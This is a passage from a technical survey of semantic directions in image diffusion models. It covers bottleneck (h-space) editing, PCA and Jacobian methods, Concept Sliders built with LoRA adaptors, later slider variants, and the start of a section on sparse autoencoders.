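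Kwon and colleagues tested consistency across steps by averaging the shift over the whole editing interval and adding that average at every step. For familiar attributes, the pictures were again almost the same, with slight differences in details such as hair. The differences were larger for attributes outside the training data, such as Pixar. Each step's shift also moved further from the average during denoising, so the consistency holds best in the early steps.

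Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023) found a similar decline in the same space in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*. They computed the most important bottleneck directions separately for each of 15 images and measured the angles between the subspaces. The subspaces were most alike at the first denoising step and became less alike at later steps. A direction from one face transferred well to another at the first step, $t=T$, but poorly at $0.6T$. Asyrp keeps adding its smile shift beyond that point, to about $0.51T$, and the shift still transfers. These results are compatible because a single direction for smiling can stay the same across faces while most of the other important directions change.

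### Directions from activation statistics

Other methods start from the activations that occur when nobody intervenes. Haas and colleagues applied principal component analysis, the GANSpace method, to h-space. They generated many faces with a model trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and saved the bottleneck activations at each step. In this model they form an 8 × 8 grid with 512 channels, or 32,768 numbers. With $C_t$ as the covariance matrix of these numbers at step $t$, the first principal component is the unit vector $v$ that maximises

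$$v^\top C_t\,v$$

Each later component maximises the same quantity while staying at right angles to the earlier ones. Several leading components changed pose, gender, age or smile when added during generation. Random vectors of the same length made only minor changes, and longer ones quickly degraded the image.

With labels, a simpler method is available. Take $n$ images with an attribute and $n$ without it, write $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ for their bottleneck activations over all steps, and average the differences:

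$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^+ - h_i^-\right)$$

Haas and colleagues labelled generated faces with an attribute classifier and computed directions from the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. A few labelled examples gave a stable smile direction, whereas the same calculation on the starting noise needed more than 200. They also inverted real photographs of 100 people, each with a neutral face and several posed expressions, and computed directions from the activations recorded during inversion. Adding these directions to generated faces produced the matching expressions.

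This last experiment connects the two kinds of description. The expressions came from photographs that the model did not generate, so the bottleneck activations must have encoded some information about faces from another source. Applying the difference between those activations then produced the same expression on new faces. Asyrp alone shows only that changing the bottleneck activations can change the generated image.

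A direction computed as a difference of means can also change attributes other than the one it is named for. Haas and colleagues used CLIP to score how far each direction changed five attributes, over ten batches of 100 faces. The "glasses" direction raised the glasses score by 0.32 but changed the age score by 0.68 and the gender score by 0.66. These sizes are only roughly comparable, because each score uses a different text pair. Faces with glasses in the training data are probably older and more often male than those without, so the difference of means includes age and gender as well as glasses.

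The remedy is to subtract from one direction the part that lies along another:

$$v_{1\perp 2} = v_1 - \frac{\langle v_1,v_2\rangle}{\|v_2\|^2}\,v_2$$

After Haas and colleagues removed the other four attributes in this way, the glasses direction changed the glasses score by 0.38, the age score by 0.13 and the gender score by 0.07. Each of the five directions now had its largest effect on its own attribute, whereas only two had before. But the new glasses direction also changed the hat score by 0.36, almost as much as the glasses score, so directions that are orthogonal in h-space evidently can still affect the same attributes in the image.

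### The reading side and the rendering side

Researchers use the Jacobian to measure how strongly the rest of the network responds to a direction, which the activations' statistics don't show. The Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives that gives the response of every output to a small change in every input. Its singular value decomposition finds the input direction that changes the output most, then the most effective direction at right angles to it, and so on. This can be done for the part of the U-Net before the bottleneck, which takes the noisy image as input, or for the part after it, which outputs the noise estimate.

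Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models*, decompose the reading side:

$$J_x = \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}, \qquad J_x v_i = \lambda_i u_i$$

Here $v_i$ is a change to the noisy image, $u_i$ is the direction in which the bottleneck activations move in response, and $\lambda_i$ is the size of that response. Distances between noisy images mean little in themselves, because most of what differs is noise. Park and colleagues therefore measure a small image change $v$ by how far it moves the bottleneck activations, $\|v\|^2 = v^\top J_x^\top J_x v$. This measure is a pullback metric, a concept from Riemannian geometry, the study of curved spaces.

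To edit a photograph, Park and colleagues invert it, denoise it to a chosen step $t$, compute the $v_i$ there, move $x_t$ along one of them, and finish sampling normally. A person then names the direction by looking at the result. Edits at the first step changed coarse attributes such as hair length, and edits halfway through changed make-up or wrinkles. Because a change to the noisy image also travels through the skip connections, these edits don't isolate the bottleneck's contribution to the image. The bottleneck determines the direction but may not carry its whole effect.

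Haas and colleagues decompose the rendering side:

$$J_h = \frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta(x_t,h_t)}{\partial h_t}$$

They hold $x_t$ and the skip connections fixed and look for the changes to $h_t$ that alter the noise estimate most. With $x_t$ fixed, $P_t$ is just a constant minus a multiple of the noise estimate, so the same directions also alter the predicted clean image most. For a 256 × 256 colour image, $J_h$ would have over six billion entries. The algorithm never writes it out:

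1. Choose $k$ random vectors in h-space and make them unit length and mutually perpendicular.
2. Multiply each by $J_h$, by computing how fast the noise estimate changes as a small amount of the vector enters the bottleneck.
3. Multiply the results by $J_h^\top$, using the same backward pass that trains neural networks.
4. Make the new vectors perpendicular again and repeat from step 2 until they settle.

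Each round stretches the vectors most along the directions with the largest effect, so they converge on the leading singular vectors. On faces, the resulting directions opened and closed the eyes or mouth and raised the eyebrows. Each direction came from a single face but had a similar effect on others. A user can also mark part of the picture to limit the search to directions that change that part.

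Principal component analysis and the rendering-side Jacobian can select different directions. Suppose a bottleneck has two channels, with standard deviations of 3 and 1 over many images. Adding 1 to the first channel changes the output by 0.1, while adding 1 to the second changes it by 2. Principal component analysis selects the first channel because it varies more, and the Jacobian selects the second because the output is more sensitive to it. The second channel also has the larger effect when each is moved by one standard deviation, changing the output by 1 × 2 = 2, compared with 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 for the first.

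If the first channel multiplies one pixel of unit-variance noise by 3 and the second multiplies another by 1, both $J_x$ and the principal components rank the first channel first. In any linear network fed with such noise, the covariance matrix equals $J_xJ_x^\top$, so the principal components and the directions $u_i$ are identical. A real U-Net isn't linear, and its Jacobian differs from image to image, so the two sets of directions can differ. Both sets describe what changes the bottleneck, but neither accounts for how later layers use those changes.

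The face experiments fit this pattern. The principal components that Haas and colleagues found mostly change global attributes such as pose and gender, and they miss eye closure, which the rendering-side Jacobian finds. Closing the eyes may account for little of the variation in the bottleneck but still clearly change the picture. The Jacobian method is also biased. It ranks directions by how much they change the noise estimate, so a useful direction with a faint effect would rank low.

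### Colour or pose

The two groups seem to disagree about what the principal components of the bottleneck change. Park and colleagues applied GANSpace, which uses principal component analysis, to the bottleneck for comparison. They used 1,000 generated images and report in an appendix that the directions mainly altered colour. Haas and colleagues found directions that changed pose, gender, age and smile.

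The two papers disagree less than they first appear to, though they still differ in the quality of their results. Park and colleagues write in their main text that their components did alter expression, rotation and age to some extent, but with severe distortion or with several attributes changing together. Haas and colleagues show a selection of components and do not claim that every one has a clear meaning.

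The most likely cause is that the two groups treat position differently. Park and colleagues sum each channel over all positions of the bottleneck grid to keep their Jacobian small, and define their version of h-space by these sums. Haas and colleagues keep the full 8 × 8 map. Turning a head requires different changes on the left and right of the picture, and a vector of channel sums doesn't record where each change belongs. Applying the same shift at every position would naturally change the whole picture, such as its colour. The two groups also used different face models, and Haas and colleagues sampled with fresh noise at each step, so the summing may not be the only reason. Running both versions of the analysis on one model would show whether it is.

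### Directions learned by training

Other methods train the directions themselves. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) generate two images from the same noise, adding a shift to the U-Net's bottleneck activations for the second. They pick the shift at random from $K$ candidates and give it a random strength. A second network, the reconstructor, predicts from the two images which shift was used and how strong it was. Training adjusts the candidate shifts and the reconstructor together, so each shift's effect becomes easy to tell from the others.

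A shift can have a recognisable effect that is not meaningful. In early trials on handwritten digits, the shifts turned every digit into a fixed, meaningless pattern, which made the reconstructor's task trivial. Penalising the size of the change did not fix this, so Zhang and colleagues trained a discriminator on shifted and unshifted images, which pushes the shifts towards plausible pictures.

In text-to-image models, the prompt also alters the bottleneck. Park and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion's leading directions depend on the prompt. With the prompt "lion", all the top directions made a picture more like a lion. Across 50 captions, similar prompts gave similar sets of directions, though this relationship weakened in the later steps. In their earlier preprint, directions that worked across many images did so only when the images shared a prompt, and a few directions changed the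 picture abruptly.

In *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2023) use prompts as supervision to learn bottleneck vectors. They generate pictures from a prompt such as "a photo of a female doctor", then add noise to them and train one vector so that the frozen model can denoise them when the prompt mentions only a doctor. The vector has to supply the missing information that the doctor is a woman. Training minimizes the ordinary noise-prediction error, so the method needs neither CLIP nor labelled photographs. They use such vectors to balance the genders in generated pictures of a profession and to steer generation away from unsafe content.

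*NoiseCLR*, by Dalva and Yanardag (2023), finds directions without naming any concept, using a small set of unlabelled images of one kind, such as faces or cats. Each direction is a learned embedding that enters the model where the prompt would, rather than a vector in h-space. Its effect on an image is the change it makes to the noise estimate. Training makes these changes similar when the same direction is applied to different images, and dissimilar when the directions differ. As in the method of Zhang and colleagues, the criterion for a direction is a consistent and distinctive effect, and a person works out afterwards what it means.

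### Uses and limits

*GeoNaviDiff* (2026) keeps Asyrp's three phases and adds a method for choosing a path that follows the local geometry of h-space. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) uses the bottleneck to guide images towards an artist's overall style. Its evidence that the bottleneck represents style is that activations for different artists' pictures form separate clusters at several noise levels. Kwon and colleagues had found that Asyrp seldom changes the overall style or the objects around the main subject, but information about style can be present in the bottleneck even if one way of searching for directions fails to use it. An earlier application, *ColorwAI* (2024), recolours textile designs and considers both Asyrp and directions that cross a boundary between classes, as InterFaceGAN's do.

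Most of the clearest results come from faces. The eyes and mouth are in nearly the same place in every photograph in a face dataset, so each position in the bottleneck grid corresponds to nearly the same part of the face. When Haas and colleagues repeated their unsupervised searches on models that generate churches and bedrooms, the directions still changed the images but were harder to interpret. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs of a thousand kinds of object, Kwon and colleagues found no single region of h-space for oranges. One orange, several oranges and a cut orange had different representations, and the researchers had to gather similar pictures before they could learn an edit.

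Unsupervised methods also find entangled directions. In Park and colleagues' experiments, a direction that added a beard also turned a woman into a man, and one that lengthened hair also turned a man into a woman. They attribute this to the training photographs, which contain few bearded women or long-haired men. Such a direction may accurately reflect what the model learned but still be a poor tool for changing one attribute.

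The bottleneck also doesn't contain all the information about the image. Haas and colleagues generated two faces and swapped their bottleneck activations at every step, while keeping all the noise the same. High-level attributes such as gender swapped, but the backgrounds stayed. The noisy image and the skip connections supply the remaining information. So if adding a direction in the bottleneck fails to change the background, the model may still represent it elsewhere, and an ablation in the bottleneck can't show that a concept is absent from the network.

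### Generators without a bottleneck

A diffusion transformer has no bottleneck, so no layer stands out as the place to look for semantic directions. It also doesn't compress its input the way a U-Net does. The face model's bottleneck has a sixth as many numbers as its image. The largest model of Peebles and Xie cuts a 32 × 32 latent into 2 × 2 patches, which gives 256 vectors of 1,152 numbers, or 72 times as many numbers as the latent.

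Researchers can still compute principal components, differences of means and the rendering-side Jacobian after this change, because these can be computed at any block. The basic design of Peebles and Xie also has no long skip connections around the blocks, so the activations after a block, together with the step number and the conditioning information, determine that step's noise estimate. Exchanging activations, as was done with faces, would therefore transfer the whole estimate, including the background. It is less clear whether the activations behave as simply as those in h-space. Park and colleagues rely on straight-line distances in the bottleneck being meaningful, and they leave open whether this holds in a transformer.

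Other geometric methods don't require choosing a layer. *The Spacetime of Diffusion Models* (2025) considers a metric that measures a change to the starting noise by its effect on the finished image. This metric covers the entire generator, whatever its architecture. However, *Isometric Representation Learning for Disentangled Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that this takes a lot of computation, because the Jacobian has to be computed through every denoising step, and there may be 100. *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) instead uses the score function, which is the noise estimate up to a scaling factor, so it needs only one step. These metrics show which changes to the noisy image matter, but they don't identify where in the network a concept is represented.

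Attention layers have taken over part of the bottleneck's role in editing. *FluxSpace* (Dalva, Venkatesh and Yanardag, 2024) edits images by changing the outputs of the joint attention layers in Flux, a text-to-image transformer. These edits act at many layers and do not depend on a single compressed code.

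## Concept sliders

A direction can also be a change to a model's weights, which both U-Nets and transformers have. In *Concept Sliders*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) trained small weight changes that each adjust one attribute of a picture, such as a person's age, the weather or the rust on a car. The user multiplies the change by a positive or negative number and generates the picture again from the same prompt and starting noise.

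### Low-rank adaptation

A layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W_0$. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number in that matrix. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed for language models, leaves $W_0$ alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$h = W_0x + \alpha BAx$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d\times r$ and $A$ is $r\times k$, where the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. For a 1,280 × 1,280 matrix, a rank-4 adaptor has 4 × (1,280 + 1,280) = 10,240 trainable numbers instead of about 1.6 million. $B$ starts at zero, so the adaptor has no effect until training changes it. After training, a user can add $\alpha BA$ to $W_0$ once, and the model then runs as fast as it did without the adaptor.

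With rank 1, $A$ is a single row $a^\top$ and $B$ a single column $b$, so the adaptor adds $\alpha\,b\,(a^\top x)$. This shifts the output along $b$ in proportion to the input's component along $a$. A higher-rank adaptor adds several such terms together. Hu and colleagues hypothesised that adapting a trained model to a new task takes only a low-rank change. In GPT-3, they found that a rank of one or two could be enough, even though the full rank was as high as 12,288.

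### Training a slider

To make an age slider, Gandikota and colleagues start from three prompts: a target concept $c$ ("person"), a version with more of the attribute, $c_+$ ("old person"), and one with less, $c_-$ ("young person"). They want the edited model to favour images $X$ that fit $c_+$ better than $c_-$:

$$P^*(X\mid c) \propto P(X\mid c)\left(\frac{P(c_+\mid X)}{P(c_-\mid X)}\right)^{\eta}$$

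By Bayes' rule, $P(c_+\mid X)$ equals $P(X\mid c_+)P(c_+)/P(X)$. In the ratio $P(X)$ cancels, and the prompt probabilities are constants that vanish when we take the gradient of the logarithm with respect to $X$. At a given noise level, a diffusion model's noise estimate is proportional to minus this gradient, so the same relation holds for noise estimates:

$$\epsilon^*(x_t,c) = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c) + \eta\left(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c_+) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c_-)\right)$$

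This target score, like classifier-free guidance, exaggerates the difference between two predictions. In each training step, the model partly denoises random noise to get $x_t$. The frozen model then makes its three predictions on $x_t$, and training adjusts $A$ and $B$ so that the prediction of the model with the adaptor, given only the prompt "person", moves closer to the target. The method needs no photographs. Training fixes $\eta$, but $\alpha$ remains adjustable afterwards, and raising it strengthens the edit in the same way as retraining with a larger $\eta$.

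The difference between "old person" and "young person" can include more than age. If the model's old people are more often men, the slider will change gender too, much as the "glasses" direction in the U-Net bottleneck also changed age. Gandikota and colleagues therefore add a set $\mathcal{P}$ of prompts for attributes that should stay fixed, such as the names of races:

$$\epsilon^*(x_t,c) = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c) + \eta\sum_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\left(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,(c_+,p)) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,(c_-,p))\right)$$

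Each term now compares an old and a young person of the same race, so racial differences should largely cancel out. This protects only the attributes that are listed.

Some changes are hard to put into words. For these, Gandikota and colleagues use pairs of pictures, $x^A$ and $x^B$, that differ in one respect, such as small and large eyes. They add noise $\epsilon$ to both, run the model on the first with the adaptor at negative strength ($\theta_-$) and on the second at positive strength ($\theta_+$), and minimise

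$$\|\epsilon_{\theta_-}(x_t^A)-\epsilon\|^2 + \|\epsilon_{\theta_+}(x_t^B)-\epsilon\|^2$$

The hair is the same in both pictures, so a weight change that improves it at positive strength makes it worse at negative strength, and the adaptor learns little about hair. A change in eye size reduces the error at both strengths.

They also used this method to copy the effects of single channels in StyleGAN3, a GAN. They scaled a channel that controls the cheekbones, collected the resulting faces, and trained a slider on them. The slider reproduces the channel's effect in SDXL, but the diffusion model gains no counterpart to the channel's value.

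Gandikota and colleagues keep $\alpha$ at zero for the first steps of generation, so that the unedited model sets the layout before the slider changes the attribute within it. Turning the slider on earlier gives a stronger edit but alters the layout more. In a test on 2,500 images, the best balance came from turning it on between timesteps 750 and 850, counting down from 1,000. Asyrp's schedule is almost the opposite, editing from the first step and stopping about halfway.

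### Strength and side effects

Gandikota and colleagues compared sliders in SDXL with two other editing methods. Prompt-to-Prompt adds a word to the prompt and uses the original picture's cross-attention maps to preserve its layout. Composition starts with the ordinary prompt and then adds guidance towards another, such as "old person". In each table cell, the first number is the rise in CLIP score for the text describing the edit, and the second is the LPIPS distance from the original picture.

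| Attribute | Prompt-to-Prompt | Composition | Concept slider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age | 1.10 / 0.15 | 3.14 / 0.13 | 3.93 / 0.06 |
| Hair | 3.45 / 0.15 | 5.14 / 0.15 | 5.59 / 0.10 |
| Sky | 0.43 / 0.15 | 1.55 / 0.14 | 1.56 / 0.13 |
| Rusty | 7.67 / 0.25 | 6.67 / 0.18 | 7.60 / 0.09 |

The sliders made the smallest change to the picture for all four attributes and the strongest edit for three. For the sky, their advantage over composition was negligible. The figures come from a single slider strength, so they don't show how the methods compare across a range of edits.

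The age slider changed a person's apparent race or gender in 10% of pictures, compared with 33% for Prompt-to-Prompt and 38% for composition. Without the extra prompts for race and gender, the slider's rate rose to 36%. Most of its advantage here therefore seems to come from those prompts, which the baselines lacked, rather than from the use of weights. Removing the prompts also raised the LPIPS distance from 0.06 to 0.17 and lowered the CLIP gain from 3.93 to 3.39.

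In a second ablation, training without the low-rank constraint gave a distance of 0.23, a CLIP gain of 3.18 and a race or gender change in 19% of pictures. The constraint evidently helps keep the rest of the picture unchanged, but this experiment didn't compare different low ranks.

Side effects persist in practice. *VIBE* (2026) describes an image editor whose developers used Concept Sliders to produce training pairs. They required gender to stay the same for every slider, and allowed an age change of at most three years for sliders that weren't about age.

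For the eye-size slider, Gandikota and colleagues measured the eyes with a face-parsing network. The slider increased the average eye area to 2.75 times the original, with an LPIPS distance of 0.06. Two methods that teach a model a new concept from example pictures, Custom Diffusion and Textual Inversion, enlarged the eyes less and had LPIPS distances above 0.2. They also picked up irrelevant properties of the examples, such as blonde hair or blue eyes.

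Sliders can also improve a model's drawing. Raters found distorted hands in 62% of 150 SDXL pictures but in only 22% of the pictures made with a "fix hands" slider from the same prompts and noise. A general "repair" slider won 80% of 250 comparisons for realism. However, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) improved when the slider ran in reverse, towards more distortion, which is a reason for caution about the later experiments that rely on FID.

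### Combining sliders

Several sliders can act at once because their weight changes add up:

$$W = W_0 + \sum_k \alpha_k B_kA_k$$

Gandikota and colleagues show pictures with up to 50 sliders active and report no loss of quality. But adding the sliders' weight changes together doesn't guarantee that their effects on the image add up, because each slider alters the inputs of later layers, where other sliders also act.

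Chen, Wei and Yin (2026) measured the interference in *Measured Sliders*. They trained five sliders for SDXL, for brightness, saturation, warmth, contrast and tint, and tried every pair and triple. All the active properties moved in the requested direction in 96.7% of pictures for pairs and 86.1% for triples. Only 45.2% of pairs and 15.1% of triples passed a stricter test, which also required each effect to be large enough and near its target, the inactive properties to stay roughly constant, and the picture to remain similar to the original. These sliders were explicitly trained to avoid side effects, so the result casts doubt on precise control with 50 ordinary ones.

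### The scale of a slider

The number $\alpha$ has no natural unit. Ageing a face may take a strength of 1 in one slider and 8 in another, and equal steps in $\alpha$ can produce unequal steps in age. In *FreeSliders*, Ezra, Zisling and colleagues (2025) point out that the usual CLIP measure doesn't detect these uneven steps, because it compares the neutral picture with a picture at just one strength. A slider whose effect jumps and then stalls can still score well. To correct this, they generate test pictures at strengths up to 16, find the point where the edit is no longer worth the damage to the picture, and space the steps so that the CLIP score rises evenly.

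FreeSliders uses no adaptor. At each generation step after the first few, it computes the target score directly by running the frozen model with the base, positive and negative prompts. On ten attributes in Stable Diffusion 1.4, its range of variation was 2.85, against 2.54 for Concept Sliders, a difference smaller than the reported spread. Its LPIPS distance was clearly lower, at 0.018 against 0.062, and its smoothness was about the same.

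The method also works for video and audio. Generating a picture took 9.5 seconds instead of 6.5, while a Concept Slider needed 22 minutes of training, so by these figures training a slider saves time overall only after about 440 pictures. The adaptors of *Text Slider* (2025) can be reused across diffusion architectures without retraining.

A negative strength doesn't always give the opposite edit. Gandikota and colleagues found roughly symmetric changes for attributes with antonyms, such as expensive and cheap, but the "glasses" slider had little range on the negative side because a face without glasses has none to remove.

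Golenderov, Mazyar and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext*, encountered a less obvious asymmetry. FLUX.1 Kontext is a transformer that edits an existing picture. It predicts a velocity $v$, which plays a role similar to the noise estimate. To train an adaptor that switches on lamps, they run the model on the same input at strengths $+s$ and $-s$ and take the difference:

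$$\Delta = \frac{v(+s)-v(-s)}{2s}$$

Subtracting one run from the other cancels what they have in common and leaves the adaptor's own contribution. The method computes this contribution for switching a lamp on ($\Delta_A$) and for switching it off in the same room ($\Delta_B$), then adds $\|\Delta_A+\Delta_B\|^2$ to the loss so that the two point in opposite directions. Unlike the target score of Concept Sliders, this term doesn't rely on the unedited model's predictions, which would be unreliable if the model hasn't learned how switching on a lamp changes a room. About 320 pairs of pictures were enough for training.

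Even so, they use the negative strength only in training and switch lamps off with a second adaptor. A bright lamp can wash out colours and hide detail, so the second adaptor has to invent what was there rather than just reverse the effect of adding light. In their tiny comparison of five systems, the first adaptor had the best overall score, but an AI judge rated the physical plausibility of its pictures at only 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 5.

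### Directions without named attributes

Someone has to choose the attribute before training any of these sliders. Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SliderSpace*, instead look for the ways in which a model's pictures of one thing already vary. They generate about 5,000 pictures from a single prompt, such as "picture of a monster", using different starting noise. CLIP turns the predicted clean image at each step into a vector, $\phi$, and principal component analysis of these vectors gives the directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$

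Each component then gets its own adaptor. If $\Delta\phi_i$ is the change in the CLIP vector when adaptor $i$ is active, training minimises

$$\sum_i \left(1-\cos(\Delta\phi_i, v_i)\right)$$

The components are at right angles to one another, so the adaptors learn different changes. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, names each slider based on pairs of pictures made with and without it. Finding 64 directions takes under two hours on one graphics card.

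Most of the experiments use SDXL-DMD, a four-step version of SDXL whose pictures for a given prompt tend to look alike. For each concept, Gandikota and colleagues generated 2,500 pictures, switching on three of 32 sliders at random for each picture. The pictures became more varied as measured by DreamSim, a measure of perceptual distance, while their CLIP match to the prompt stayed similar. Some increase in variety is almost inevitable because the sliders push pictures along the axes on which they vary most, so the human comparisons are more informative. The table gives the share of comparisons that SliderSpace won.

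| SliderSpace against | More diverse | More useful | More creative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SDXL-DMD | 72.4% | 66.0% | 68.1% |
| SDXL-DMD with prompts expanded by a language model | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| SDXL | 65.3% | 61.2% | 59.2% |

Another SliderSpace test decomposed "artwork in the style of a famous artist" into 64 directions and compared the results with pictures prompted by 4,388 artist names that enthusiasts had collected by hand. People judged the SliderSpace pictures about as diverse as the named-artist ones (a 54% win rate) and more useful (63%). Measured by FID, ten SliderSpace directions covered the range of styles as well as 64 hand-chosen Concept Sliders. The test also included the missing comparison of ranks, in which rank-1 adaptors did better than higher-rank ones given the same amount of training.

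SliderSpace depends heavily on CLIP. When Gandikota and colleagues analysed the predicted images instead of their CLIP vectors, the sliders controlled colour, texture and shape rather than meaning. The directions therefore reflect how CLIP organises the model's images, which may differ from how the generator organises them. *ELROND* (Skierś, Kaczmarczyk et al., 2026) argues that CLIP can miss some kinds of variation and register others that the generator can't produce on demand.

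ELROND takes its directions from the generator's own gradients. Skierś and colleagues generate 10,000 pictures from one prompt, such as "a picture of a cat", and pick two of them, $i$ and $j$. They add noise to picture $i$, let the model predict the clean image $P_t$, and ask how the embedding $e$ of the word "cat" would have to change to bring that prediction closer to picture $j$. The gradient of the squared error gives the answer:

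$$g_{ij} = \nabla_e\,\|P_t - x_0^{(j)}\|^2 = 2J^\top\left(P_t - x_0^{(j)}\right)$$

$J$ is the Jacobian of $P_t$ with respect to the embedding. Multiplying by $J^\top$ removes any part of the difference between the pictures that the word can't influence. Principal component analysis or a sparse autoencoder breaks 10,000 such gradients into directions. Adding one of these directions to the embedding edits the picture.

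Skierś and colleagues checked the method against a known answer by training a small model on drawings of squares, triangles and circles that varied in three, four and six ways respectively. The method estimated three, four and eight. The directions it found covered at least 94% of the correct space for every shape, but for circles about a quarter of what it found lay outside that space.

No such answer exists for the large models, where the directions changed pictures about three times as much as random vectors of the same length, with average DreamSim distances of 0.22 to 0.29 against 0.07 to 0.10. For all five concepts tested, the sparse-autoencoder version also brought SDXL-DMD's pictures closer to the original SDXL's than SliderSpace did. For "monster", SliderSpace left them further from the original SDXL's than they were with no intervention.

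An ELROND direction is a vector in the space of word embeddings, so any embedding has a definite position along it. But every picture from the same prompt starts from the same embedding, so the position doesn't indicate whether the model drew a fluffy cat or a short-haired one. The sparse autoencoder's activations don't indicate this either, because they describe gradients between pairs of pictures.

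### Effects without activations

A Concept Slider consists entirely of the change it makes, so there is no position along it to measure in an ordinary picture. Training an age slider means comparing the model's output with a target, without testing whether anything inside the unedited model tracks age. Researchers can measure a GAN unit, or even an Asyrp direction, on an ordinary picture, but a slider at $\alpha=0$ adds nothing to the model. A slider therefore has no activation-based description and has to be named for its effect.

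When a rank-1 adaptor is attached, it computes a single number, $a^\top x$, that varies with the input. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, recorded such numbers in a language model they had adapted for reasoning. The 448 components of their adaptor were about as easy to interpret as ordinary neurons. One, for example, was active on the word "Wait". But attempts to steer the model with these components were inconclusive and needed more than 50 times the normal activation.

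These numbers belong to the adaptor, not the original model, and they may not match the slider's name. For example, an age slider has to work on young faces, so it may activate on faces of any age, and someone who looked only at those inputs might call it a face detector.

A working slider shows that a small change to the weights can produce a particular change in the image. The "fix hands" slider, for example, shows that a small edit to SDXL can make it draw much better hands, but not that SDXL contains a variable for hand quality that is normally set too low.

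For example, suppose a model draws every sky blue. One direction $a$ in its activations marks the positions where the sky will be, and another direction $b$ makes later layers add red. Adding the rank-1 change $\alpha\,b\,a^\top$ to the weights creates a slider that turns the sky smoothly from blue to red as $\alpha$ increases. The slider works even though the original model has no representation of sunsets, because it never drew one.

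In *Measured Sliders*, Chen and colleagues define lighting direction as the average brightness of the right half of the picture minus that of the left half. They trained a rank-4 adaptor to change this number while holding other measurements constant. On 553 prompts, the number rose steadily with the slider in 98.9% of cases. This gives little reason to think SDXL already computed the formula, because the researchers chose it themselves and then trained weights to change its value.

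Sliders trained from text provide somewhat more evidence, because the target comes from the model's own responses to "old person" and "young person". The model must therefore distinguish those prompts, but it is unclear whether it also represents age when the prompt is just "person".

SliderSpace directions for a person's appearance and age still have recognisable effects on dogs, which also suggests that the adaptors did not build their effects from nothing. However, *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports that, in language models, the directions adaptors introduce lie about 74° from those of the base model, whatever the rank. Sparse autoencoders trained on the base model also failed to reconstruct the adaptors' contribution. A small weight change can evidently introduce something that the original activations hardly contain.

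A direct test would have to examine activations. A researcher could record how an age slider shifts the activations in one layer, then check whether the unedited model's activations for old and young faces differ along the same direction. If they do, the researcher could remove that direction while the unedited model generates an "old person". A younger face would be evidence that the model itself uses the direction to depict age.

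## Training sparse autoencoders on diffusion models

A feature in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has both an activation and an effect, unlike a concept slider. The SAE learns one vector to measure how strongly the feature is present and another to add to the activations, and these vectors can differ. Researchers took SAEs from work on language models and applied them to image generators with few changes.

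### The encoder and the decoder

An SAE takes one activation vector $h$, such as the 1,280 numbers at one position in SDXL Turbo, and computes an activation $s_i$ for each of its $n$ features:

$$s = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{act}}\big)$$

It then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum:

$$\hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,s + b_{\text{pre}} = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i f_i$$

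Here $f_i$, the decoder direction of feature $i$, is column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and the two $b$ terms are offsets. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to reduce the squared error $\|h-\hat h\|^2$ over millions of activation vectors.

An SAE usually has several times as many features as there are numbers in $h$, so without a further restriction it could copy every vector perfectly using meaningless features. The function $\sigma$ supplies the restriction. Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the $k$ largest values and set the others to zero, a rule that researchers now call TopK. The main alternative, ReLU, sets only negative values to zero. It needs an extra penalty to keep most activations at zero:

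$$\mathcal{L} = \|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i s_i$$

TopK fixes the number of active features in advance. With the penalty, the number varies from vector to vector, and the researcher has to tune $\lambda$. Neither has become standard, and *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) tests five variants.

Some features die during training. Under TopK, a feature that never reaches the top $k$ contributes nothing to $\hat h$, so its weights receive no gradient and it stays inactive. A common remedy is an auxiliary loss. It takes the error $e = h-\hat h$ that the live features leave behind and makes the dead features with the highest values try to rebuild it:

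$$\mathcal{L} = \|h-\hat h\|^2 + \alpha\,\|e - W_{\text{dec}}\,s_{\text{dead}}\|^2$$

This moves the dead features towards whatever the others have missed.

Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ largely determines when feature $i$ is active, and column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ determines what it adds. In the earlier example of a layer with two channels, a tree adds (1, 1) and a car adds (1, 0), so a position with an amount $t$ of tree and $c$ of car has the activations $(t+c,\ t)$. An encoder row of (0, 1) recovers $t$, and a row of (1, −1) recovers $c$. With (1, 1) and (1, 0) as the decoder columns, the SAE rebuilds every such vector exactly, even though the tree feature's encoder row and decoder column point 45° apart.

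With either loss, training compares $h$ with $\hat h$ without running the rest of the generator to produce an image. A feature can therefore account for much of the activations even if later layers hardly respond to it. Researchers need separate experiments to find out how a feature affects the image.

### CLIP embeddings and the bottleneck

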